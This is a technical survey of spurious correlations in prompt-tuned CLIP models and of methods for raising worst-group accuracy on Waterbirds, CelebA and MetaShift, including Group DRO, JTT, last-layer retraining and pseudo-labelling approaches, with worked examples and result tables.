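# Spurious correlations in prompt-tuned vision-language models, and raising worst-group accuracy without group annotations

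## CLIP, prompt tuning and how worst-group accuracy is measured

Image classifiers often mislabel pictures of waterbirds on land, such as a mallard in front of a bamboo forest. If nearly every waterbird in the training images has water behind it, a classifier can do well in training by recognising the water. Such a classifier labels the mallard in the forest a landbird. The background here is a *spurious attribute*, a property of the image that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Gender is a spurious attribute in portrait collections where most of the blond people are women. A classifier that learns to recognise blond hair from these portraits tends to fail on blond men.

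Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have this problem too. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One way to adapt CLIP to a new task with little compute is *prompt tuning*, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It usually raises average accuracy but sometimes lowers accuracy on the exceptions. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one of the larger CLIP models on celebrity portraits before and after tuning it to recognise blond hair. Average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 94.4%, but accuracy on the group of portraits where the model did worst fell from 82.9% to 23.9%.

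The standard fix gives rare kinds of images more weight in training. This requires someone to label the background or gender in every training image, which is expensive for a large dataset. Much of the research since 2019 has therefore looked for ways to avoid this manual labeling, including using CLIP itself to produce the labels.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N = 32,768 in the paper) and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between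 two vectors. The loss is low when the N true pairs have high similarity and the N² − N mismatched pairs have low similarity.

After this training CLIP can sort images into classes for which it has had no labelled examples, which is *zero-shot classification*. The user writes one text per class, for instance "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder turns these into vectors w₁ and w₂, the image encoder turns the picture x into a vector f, and the class with the most similar text wins. As a probability the rule reads:

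p(y = i | x) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

The sum runs over all classes, and τ is a number called the temperature. Suppose a picture has similarity 0.28 with the waterbird text and 0.25 with the landbird text. Radford and colleagues let training adjust τ but never let 1/τ exceed 100. At that limit the two scores become 28 and 25, and the probability of "waterbird" is about 95%. With a multiplier of 30 it is about 71%. The temperature never changes which class comes out on top, but it does change the probabilities, and so it matters as soon as someone trains on them. (Jiang and colleagues set τ to 30 in a formula that divides by τ. Taken literally, this would put every two-class prediction very close to 50%, so 30 is presumably the multiplier.)

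Radford and colleagues point out that the rule is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. On ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. The texts do not have to describe the task's classes. Using "a bird in a forest" and "a bird on water" sorts the same image embeddings by background instead of species.

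The procedure's weakness is its sensitivity to wording. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points by using the sentence "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone, and by another 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences. In an example from *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101, a smaller object dataset, by more than five points. Because nobody can search all possible sentences by hand, the paper proposes replacing the words around the class name with learned vectors.

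### CoOp: training the prompt

Their method, Context Optimization or CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with vectors that training can adjust. The prompt for class i becomes

tᵢ = [v₁, v₂, …, v_M, cᵢ]

where cᵢ is the ordinary word embedding of the class name and v₁ to v_M are free vectors of the same size, 512 numbers each. They start as random numbers or as the embeddings of real words. By default M is 16 and all classes share the same vectors, so CoOp trains 8,192 numbers. A variant gives every class its own set, which Zhou and colleagues found useful for some fine-grained tasks.

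In each training step, the text encoder maps the prompt of each class to a vector wᵢ. The zero-shot rule then gives the probability of each class for a training image, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Backpropagation through the text encoder updates only v₁, …, v_M, while both encoders and the class-name embeddings stay frozen.

Because the image encoder never changes, the image embeddings can be computed once and stored, as Jiang and colleagues do. It also means that tuning cannot add visual information to the embeddings. With two classes, the decision depends on whether f is closer in angle to w₁ or w₂, so the boundary between the classes is flat, and training the prompt moves it. When the embeddings contain information about both the bird and the background, the boundary can end up separating backgrounds instead of birds. Minimising the average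 loss does little to prevent this when bird type and background nearly always match.

Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets. With 16 training images per class, it beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average, and by more than 45 on satellite images. These are accuracies over whole test sets, which can rise while accuracy on a small part of the test set falls sharply. A spurious correlation is also hard to detect by inspecting the prompt. According to *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), the tuned prompt generally remains a continuous vector, and the change in its meaning is not directly observable. A reader could see that a hand-written prompt mentioned water, but could not see this in a list of 8,192 numbers. Evidence of a spurious correlation therefore has to come from the model's errors, sorted by kind of image.

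### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the gap

The usual way of sorting them comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A *group* is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Groups that break the usual pairing and are therefore rare in training, such as waterbirds on land, are *minority groups*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on:

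worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct images in g / all images in g)

The *gap* is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. A small gap does not by itself mean a classifier is good, since one with 60% accuracy in every group has a gap of zero.

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the highest group loss. They used photographs from CUB, a collection of bird pictures sorted by species. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Using CUB's pixel-level outlines, they cut out the birds and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of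 the landbirds on land.

The training set has 4,795 images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of each group. The table shows these sizes alongside the make-up of the test set. The last column gives invented accuracies for a classifier that relies on the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Share of test set | Accuracy (invented) |
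|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 39% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 39% | 75% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 11% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 11% | 95% |

The worst-group accuracy is 60%, for waterbirds on land. The average is less straightforward because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds, with 642 waterbirds and a little over 2,200 landbirds on each. They did so because a test set with the training mix would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy for that group reliably. They could choose the mix only because they made the images themselves.

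Average accuracy can be computed in two ways. Counting correct answers over the whole test set gives the invented classifier 84.9%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by that group's share of the *training* set, which gives 96.7%. The same errors therefore produce a gap between average and worst-group accuracy of 24.9 points with the plain average and 36.7 with the weighted one. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on the weighted average, 50% on the plain one, and 0% on its worst group.

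Both averages are valid. The weighted one estimates accuracy on new images drawn like the training images, and the plain one estimates accuracy when the background carries no information about the bird. But papers do not always make clear which they use. Jiang and colleagues define the gap against "overall accuracy" without giving the weights. For a linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen image embeddings, they report an average of 97.6% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 65.9%. The 97.6% must be a weighted average, because every group makes up at least 11% of the test images and errors on the worst group alone would limit a plain average to 96.2%. Most of their other Waterbirds figures would fit either method. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights, so it is safer than averages or gaps for comparing Waterbirds results across papers.

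Waterbirds also has flaws. Its images are collages, and Hill and colleagues mention that some of its labels are known to be wrong, though they use the standard, uncorrected labels for all their results.

### CelebA and MetaShift

CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity portraits with a list of recorded attributes for each face. Sagawa and colleagues changed none of the pictures. They took blond hair as the label and gender, which CelebA records as male or not male, as the spurious attribute, and they kept the official division into training, validation and test sets. The training set has 162,770 images. Hill and colleagues give these group sizes:

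| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so being a man strongly predicts not being blond. Being a woman is a weak predictor of hair colour, since 24% of the women are blond and women without blond hair are the largest group. CelebA therefore has one rare group that goes against the correlation, blond men, while Waterbirds has two. Labelling every man "not blond" misclassifies less than 1% of the training images.

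The CelebA test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set, so the two ways of averaging hardly differ. It has only 180 blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point. If two methods differ by a point or two in worst-group accuracy, one may have classified only three more portraits correctly. Sagawa and colleagues report 47.8% worst-group accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points due to the size of the group alone.

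MetaShift, which Weixin Liang and James Zou published in 2022, is a "dataset of datasets" for testing how classifiers cope when the context of an object changes. The version relevant here is a cat-versus-dog classification task. Jiang and colleagues say that most of its cats are indoors and most of its dogs outdoors, so of the four groups, cats outdoors and dogs indoors are the exceptions. Their description doesn't give group sizes, but many of their worst-group accuracies (81.5%, 83.1%, 84.6%, 87.7%, 90.8%) match a whole number of correct images out of 65, which would fit a worst group of about 65 test images. If that is right, one image changes the accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and small differences on MetaShift are even less reliable than those on CelebA.

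MetaShift is also the easiest of the three for CLIP. The same large model that Jiang and colleagues tested on portraits has a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on it, against 43.2% on Waterbirds, so methods have much less room for improvement on MetaShift.

### What "without group annotations" can mean

A *group annotation* is a human-made record of an image's spurious attribute. Many methods are described as working without group annotations, which can mean at least three things.

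"Without group annotations" often means that the training set has no group annotations but the validation set does. Researchers use the validation set to choose the learning rate, the strength of the method and when to stop training. To make those choices by worst-group accuracy, they need group annotations for every validation image, 1,199 in Waterbirds and 19,867 in CelebA. This is much less work than annotating the training set, but the choices that depend on it can matter a good deal. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose when to stop training the models in their main comparison.

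Tuning on Waterbirds is easier than it would be in practice, because the validation set, like the test set, splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, while a random sample of the same size from the training data would contain about 14. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. A method can also benefit from the even split without using group annotations. Hill and colleagues found an example in last-layer retraining, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits only its final layer on held-out images. An earlier version of the method balanced the classes but not the groups, and it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They attribute the improvement to the held-out images, which came from the validation set and so were already closer to balanced across groups.

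A stricter claim is that neither the training set nor the validation set has group annotations. Plain CoOp works in this setting because it uses only class labels.

The claim can also mean that nobody has annotated any image but somebody has *named* the attribute, as in Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), the method of Jiang and colleagues. For example, someone has to know that the background misleads the model and write a description of each kind of background. CLIP's zero-shot rule then gives every image a *pseudo-label*, a value of the attribute assigned by a model instead of a person. In their results table, Jiang and colleagues list both DPT and plain CoOp as using no annotations in training or validation. This is correct by the letter of the definition, but DPT requires knowledge of the attribute that CoOp does not, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The requirement is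 easy to meet when the concern is gender or skin colour, but it cannot be met when the model has picked up a shortcut nobody suspects.

All of these methods still need human annotations on the test set, because without them nobody could compute the worst-group accuracy.

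## 2019 to 2022: reweighting groups with labels, and first attempts without them

Group DRO, the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, needs a group annotation for every training image. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 4,795 images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of those. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

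min over θ of max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the mean loss over the training images in group g. The formula does not depend on group size, so if the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest mean loss, they alone determine the objective.

An earlier algorithm for this objective picked the worst group afresh at each step, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues change the emphasis gradually. Every group has a weight q_g, and the weights sum to 1. After the network processes an image from group g with loss ℓ, the algorithm updates

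q_g ← q_g · exp(η ℓ)

and divides all the weights by their sum. It then takes an ordinary training step on the image, multiplied by q_g. The number η sets how fast the weights move. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each, η is 0.1, and their losses are 2.0 and 0.2. One update of each group shifts the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45, and ten updates at the same losses shift them to 0.86 and 0.14. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the training time.

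### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

At first, Group DRO did little to improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks until they classified nearly every training image correctly, as was common at the time, and on CelebA both Group DRO and ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has little left to minimise. The network can still fail on new images, because memorising the 56 training images of waterbirds on land does not help it classify others.

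Group DRO started to work once the network could no longer fit everything. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms of regularisation, which is any technique that limits how closely a network fits its training data. One was a penalty on large weights, up to 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting, and the other was stopping the training early. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

| Training regime | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
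|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the training data fit perfectly | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the minority groups. A regularised network has to get some training images wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those errors fall on small groups.

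Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A wider search over settings gave the figures that later papers usually quote for Group DRO, 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

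### Balancing the groups and retraining the last layer

A simpler way to use group annotations is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. In the same search, this reached 88.0% and 83.3%. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, as it is for a linear classifier, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO. For a deep network there may be no such set, and weighting by inverse group size is only a rule of thumb.

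Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared simple ways of balancing the training data with Group DRO. Their crudest method discards images until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, but worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for their own runs of Group DRO. On CelebA, Group DRO scored higher, with 86.9% against 85.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, a text dataset in which a small share of the examples contain the spurious attribute.

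Discarding images also depends less on regularisation than reweighting does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets (two of images, two of text) fell by 12 points for reweighting and by 1.5 points for discarding. Theory gives a reason in the linear case. Without regularisation, logistic regression on separable data converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Reweighting multiplies the losses by positive factors, which does not move that boundary, but removing examples can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that such maximum-margin classifiers can have a lower worst-group error after the data are balanced by removing examples, provided the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

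If 224 images are enough, the network probably does not have to learn much from them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found direct evidence for this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on their own version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised the accuracy of another network, which had seen no minority images, from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background in their predictions.

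Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), therefore retrains only the last layer, using a small held-out set with the same number of images from each group. Only this set needs group annotations. The method can fail if the network never learned the relevant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. DFR recovered the harder feature well unless the digit matched the label in every training image and the picture was much more complex, such as a photograph of a car or truck.

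The held-out set has to be balanced across groups. Hill and colleagues later found that retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training when the held-out images had the same mix of groups as the training set.

### Guessing the groups

All of these methods need human annotations of group membership for at least some training images. Several research teams tried to infer the groups instead, and each of their methods relies on an assumption about how minority images differ from the rest.

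Some methods assume that images of the same group have similar embeddings. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the training examples and treats the clusters as groups. BPA, from *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021), uses clusters to weight the images and was competitive with Group DRO on several benchmarks. However, the clusters may follow something other than the background, such as the size of the bird.

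A second family of methods assumes that a network learns the spurious attribute first, so that its early errors are mostly minority images. Learning from Failure, or LfF, from *Learning from Failure* (2020), trains two networks side by side and makes one of them biased on purpose. For an image whose correct class has predicted probability p, the biased network's loss is (1 − p^r)/r, with r between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by p^r. With r = 0.7, this factor is about 0.93 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. Compared with ordinary training, easy images therefore count for more relative to hard ones, which strengthens the bias. The second network weights each image by

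(loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

If the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the second network gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.77. For an easy image with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7, the weight is 0.13.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found that the first network needs no deliberate bias. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

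1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Run it on the training images and list those it misclassifies. This list is the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each image from the error set appears λ times and every other image once.
4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way.

JTT has to train its first network for few enough epochs, T, that the network still makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well with T between 40 and 60 and worse outside that range.

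Liu and colleagues used the training set's group annotations, which JTT does not use, to check which images ended up in the error set. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1% of the set. These figures, together with those reported for the other groups, give the set's approximate make-up. The last column shows what the second network would be trained on with λ = 20, a value chosen here for illustration.

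| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share of training set | Share with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 10% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 38% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 37% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are not a minority group. Liu and colleagues think this happens because waterbirds are the rarer class. The same calculation for CelebA gives an error set of about 14,000 portraits, roughly three quarters of them of blond women and 9% of blond men. The error set is therefore a poor detector of the minority group, but JTT benefits from the extra images. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from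 the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT apparently depends on how many images of each group the set contains, which makes it a rough form of group reweighting.

Keeping the error set fixed during the second training also helps. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 epochs. This may explain the weaker results of CVaR DRO, an older method that at each step trains on the fraction of images with the highest current loss.

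Other methods use the first network's mistakes differently. EIIL (2021) sorts the training images into inferred groups and trains a model to be invariant to those groups. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) uses the first network's predictions to choose which images a second network compares. The second network learns to give images of the same class similar embeddings, even if their spurious attributes differ.

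AFR, from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), combines the idea with last-layer retraining. It weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−γp), with an adjustment for class size, where p is the probability that the first network gave the correct class. With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.1 gets about 42 times the weight of an image of the same class with p = 0.95. In one example, this gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR improves worst-group accuracy mainly through this implicit balancing.

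### Learning the attribute from a few annotations

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA), trained a network on an existing annotated validation set to recognise the background or the gender directly. SSA then uses this network to give every training image a pseudo-label and runs Group DRO on the resulting groups.

The attribute network also learns from unannotated images by treating its confident predictions as correct labels. It becomes confident sooner about the large groups, so its pseudo-labels can become skewed towards them. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that training uses about the same number of images from each. They also split the training set so that the network assigns pseudo-labels only to images it has not trained on.

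Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, introduced PG-DRO, which keeps the uncertainty in the pseudo-labels. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. If the attribute network gives such an image a 70% probability of water, PG-DRO assigns 70% of the image's loss to the water group and 30% to the land group.

The table lists worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 networks. The figures for EIIL, SSA and PG-DRO are from Ghosal and Li, who took those for EIIL and SSA from earlier papers. The rest are from Liu and colleagues.

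| Method | Images with group annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | Validation | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| EIIL | Validation | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| PG-DRO | Validation | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

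These results are from 2021 to 2023, on a network that was already old at the time. SSA and PG-DRO roughly matched Group DRO without any annotated training images, while the methods that rely on a first network's errors did worse than Group DRO.

Each method's gain over ordinary training is harder to measure, because the baseline varies so much. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 63.2% in Ghosal and Li's comparison and 72.6% in that of Liu and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and got 85.5% with ordinary training and 85.6% with JTT. In their CelebA runs, ordinary training did better than JTT, 79.7% to 75.6%, although JTT's results varied widely between runs. A good part of the published gain may therefore come from tuning.

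### The annotated validation set

For all the methods in the table, this tuning used worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with average validation accuracy, which needs no group annotations. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four resulting accuracies are lower than those of ordinary training tuned with annotated validation data.

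Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour long training and weak penalties, the conditions under which a network memorises its minority images. This also affects methods that don't infer the groups. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, choosing settings this way lowered worst-group accuracy over the four datasets by 19.7 points for JTT, 15.6 for ordinary training and 14.9 for Group DRO, even though Group DRO had annotations for the whole training set. Discarding images to balance the groups had the smallest drop, 10.4 points.

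However, the validation set can be much smaller than usual. With a tenth of the annotated validation images, JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. With a twentieth, it did about as well on CelebA, where a twentieth is still 993 portraits, but dropped to 76.0% on Waterbirds. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, and if the sample keeps the original mix, only about seven of them are waterbirds on land. Each mistake on those seven changes the group's accuracy by 14 points, which makes it hard to tell good settings from bad ones. SSA, which also trains on the annotated images, reached 87.1% on Waterbirds with a twentieth of them, and PG-DRO reached 89.2%.

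Liu and colleagues point out that someone has to know about the spurious correlation before anyone can annotate it, even though a few dozen annotations take little work. A later method, XRM, infers groups for the validation images as well.

### Why images and labels are not enough

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue that it is impossible in general for an algorithm to find the groups without help. Their proof concerns data from several environments, such as different places or periods, mixed together with no record of which example came from where. An invariant feature directly causes the label, so its relation to the label is the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

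Their example has two features, which one can think of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. In the mixed data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these data:

- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour then follows the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. Shape then follows the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

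The two processes produce the same mixture, in which shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only colour agrees in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learner should ignore colour in the first case and shape in the second, but it cannot determine which case it is in from any amount of mixed data. If it is given the environment each example came from, it can detect which correlation changes. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture, another process with different invariant features would produce the same data.

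They also built both versions as image datasets and reversed the spurious correlation in each test set. Ordinary training scored 80.1% where colour was the feature to use and 14.5% where shape was. EIIL scored 17.8% and 67.2% on the same two datasets. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable, scored 84.7% and 66.4% because it was given the environments.

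The theorem is consistent with JTT's results because it rules out success only from the data alone, and a method can still succeed by adding an assumption that happens to be true. JTT assumes that the first network relies on the spurious feature, and on Waterbirds it largely does. If the first network relied on the bird instead, its errors would provide little information about the background, and JTT cannot detect this without annotated data.

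The alternative to an assumption is more information. Lin and colleagues consider an additional variable Z for each example, such as the time or place at which someone took the picture. Their method, ZIN, uses Z to split the data into environments where the learned features have the most unstable relation to the label, while it trains the model to avoid such features. For this to find the right ones, Z has to meet two conditions:

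- Once the invariant features are known, no way of splitting the data by Z says anything more about the label. Formally, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v), where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, X_v are the invariant features and ρ is any function that splits the data by Z.
- For every spurious feature, at least one split by Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues show that ZIN can fail if either condition does not hold. The first condition rules out using the label itself as Z, or fitting weights separately to each training example, as EIIL does. In a test on satellite images of land cover, location worked better as Z than climate data, probably because climate violates the first condition by directly helping to predict what grows in a place.

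On CelebA, Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. Ordinary training reached a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better when Z was a single other CelebA attribute, but it reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, including youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. Invariant risk minimisation with the true gender annotations reached 75.0%.

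Naming the spurious attribute is a more direct solution than finding a suitable Z. In the digit example, anyone who knows that colour is misleading can rule out the second process. Researchers still have to identify the colour of each digit, or the background of each bird, and from 2023 they did this by describing the attribute to CLIP in words.

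## 2021 to 2022: why prompt tuning teaches CLIP to use background and gender

CoOp trains only a few thousand numbers, but it can still learn to rely on background or gender, and the zero-shot rule shows how. For vectors of length 1 the cosine is simply the dot product, so with two classes the rule becomes

ln [p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 2 | x)] = (w₁ − w₂) · f / τ

The left side is the *log-odds* of class 1, which is zero when the two classes are equally likely and positive when class 1 is more likely. It depends on the text vectors only through their difference, d = w₁ − w₂, so tuning a two-class prompt amounts to choosing one direction in the embedding space. If the embeddings of water scenes differ consistently from those of land scenes, tilting d towards that difference makes every image's score depend on its background.

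Ordinary training produces such a tilt whenever it lowers the average loss. Each waterbird in the training set pulls d towards its own embedding and each landbird pushes d away, with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. In CoOp this force acts through the text encoder, so d can only move in ways that some prompt can produce. Suppose 95 of every 100 birds have the usual background. At the start p is 0.5 for every image, so all the images push equally hard, 95 towards using the background and 5 against it. As d tilts, p rises for the 95 and falls for the 5. If the background were the only cue, the tilt would stop when p reached 0.95 for the 95 and 0.05 for the 5, because the forces would then balance (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95). The log-odds at that point are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

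### A worked example

A real classifier also has a *core feature*, a property that defines the label, such as the shape of the bird. Suppose both classes are equally common and the core feature gives each bird a score x. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1.28 for waterbirds and −1.28 for landbirds, whatever the background. Classifying birds by the sign of x alone gives 90% accuracy in every group. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model of an object and its background.

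With both cues, the lowest average loss comes from

log-odds of waterbird = 2.56 x + 2.94 b

where b is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on water is now classified correctly if x is above −1.15, which is true of 99% of them. A waterbird on land needs x above +1.15, and only 55% reach that. Average accuracy is 0.95 × 99.2% + 0.05 × 55.3%, or about 97%. The background has raised the average by 7 points and lowered minority accuracy by 35.

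No classifier that uses only x and b has a higher average accuracy on this mix, so more training data with the same mix would not help the minority groups. Making the groups equal in size does help, because a water background is then as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. The odds are 1 to 1 and ln(1) = 0, so the background gets no weight and every group returns to 90%. Multiplying the loss of each minority image by 19 has the same effect. Either change lowers average accuracy on the original mix from 97% back to 90%.

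The harm also depends on how informative the core feature is. The same calculation for three strengths gives:

| Accuracy from core feature alone | Average after ordinary training | Minority groups after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 7% |
| 90% | 97% | 55% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 95% |

So the same correlation in the training data can badly harm one model and barely affect another that has better embeddings. This may be why tuning does little damage on MetaShift, where CLIP already recognises cats and dogs well.

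The example is simpler than real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, but other evidence fits it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Amend to Alignment*, attribute the failures of prompt tuning on shifted data to an unwanted alignment between the text embedding and spurious image features. Jiang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. In their bird pictures, the highlighted regions were on the birds before tuning and elsewhere after CoOp, although only the text vectors had changed. These few examples illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

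### What CLIP brings and what tuning adds

A tuned model can fail on a minority group because CLIP was already bad at classifying that group or because tuning lowered its accuracy there. Comparing zero-shot accuracy with accuracy after tuning gives a first estimate of each effect. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison for four CLIP models and for ALIGN and BLIP, two other vision-language models from 2021 and 2022. They ran all tuning for 50 epochs on the full training sets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

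| Model | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, CoOp | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, CoOp | MetaShift, zero-shot | MetaShift, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 23.9 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 78.1 | 32.2 | 84.6 | 81.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 69.6 | 28.9 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 49.1 | 62.7 | 32.2 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
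| ALIGN | 53.7 | 26.3 | 75.9 | 22.2 | 89.2 | 81.5 |
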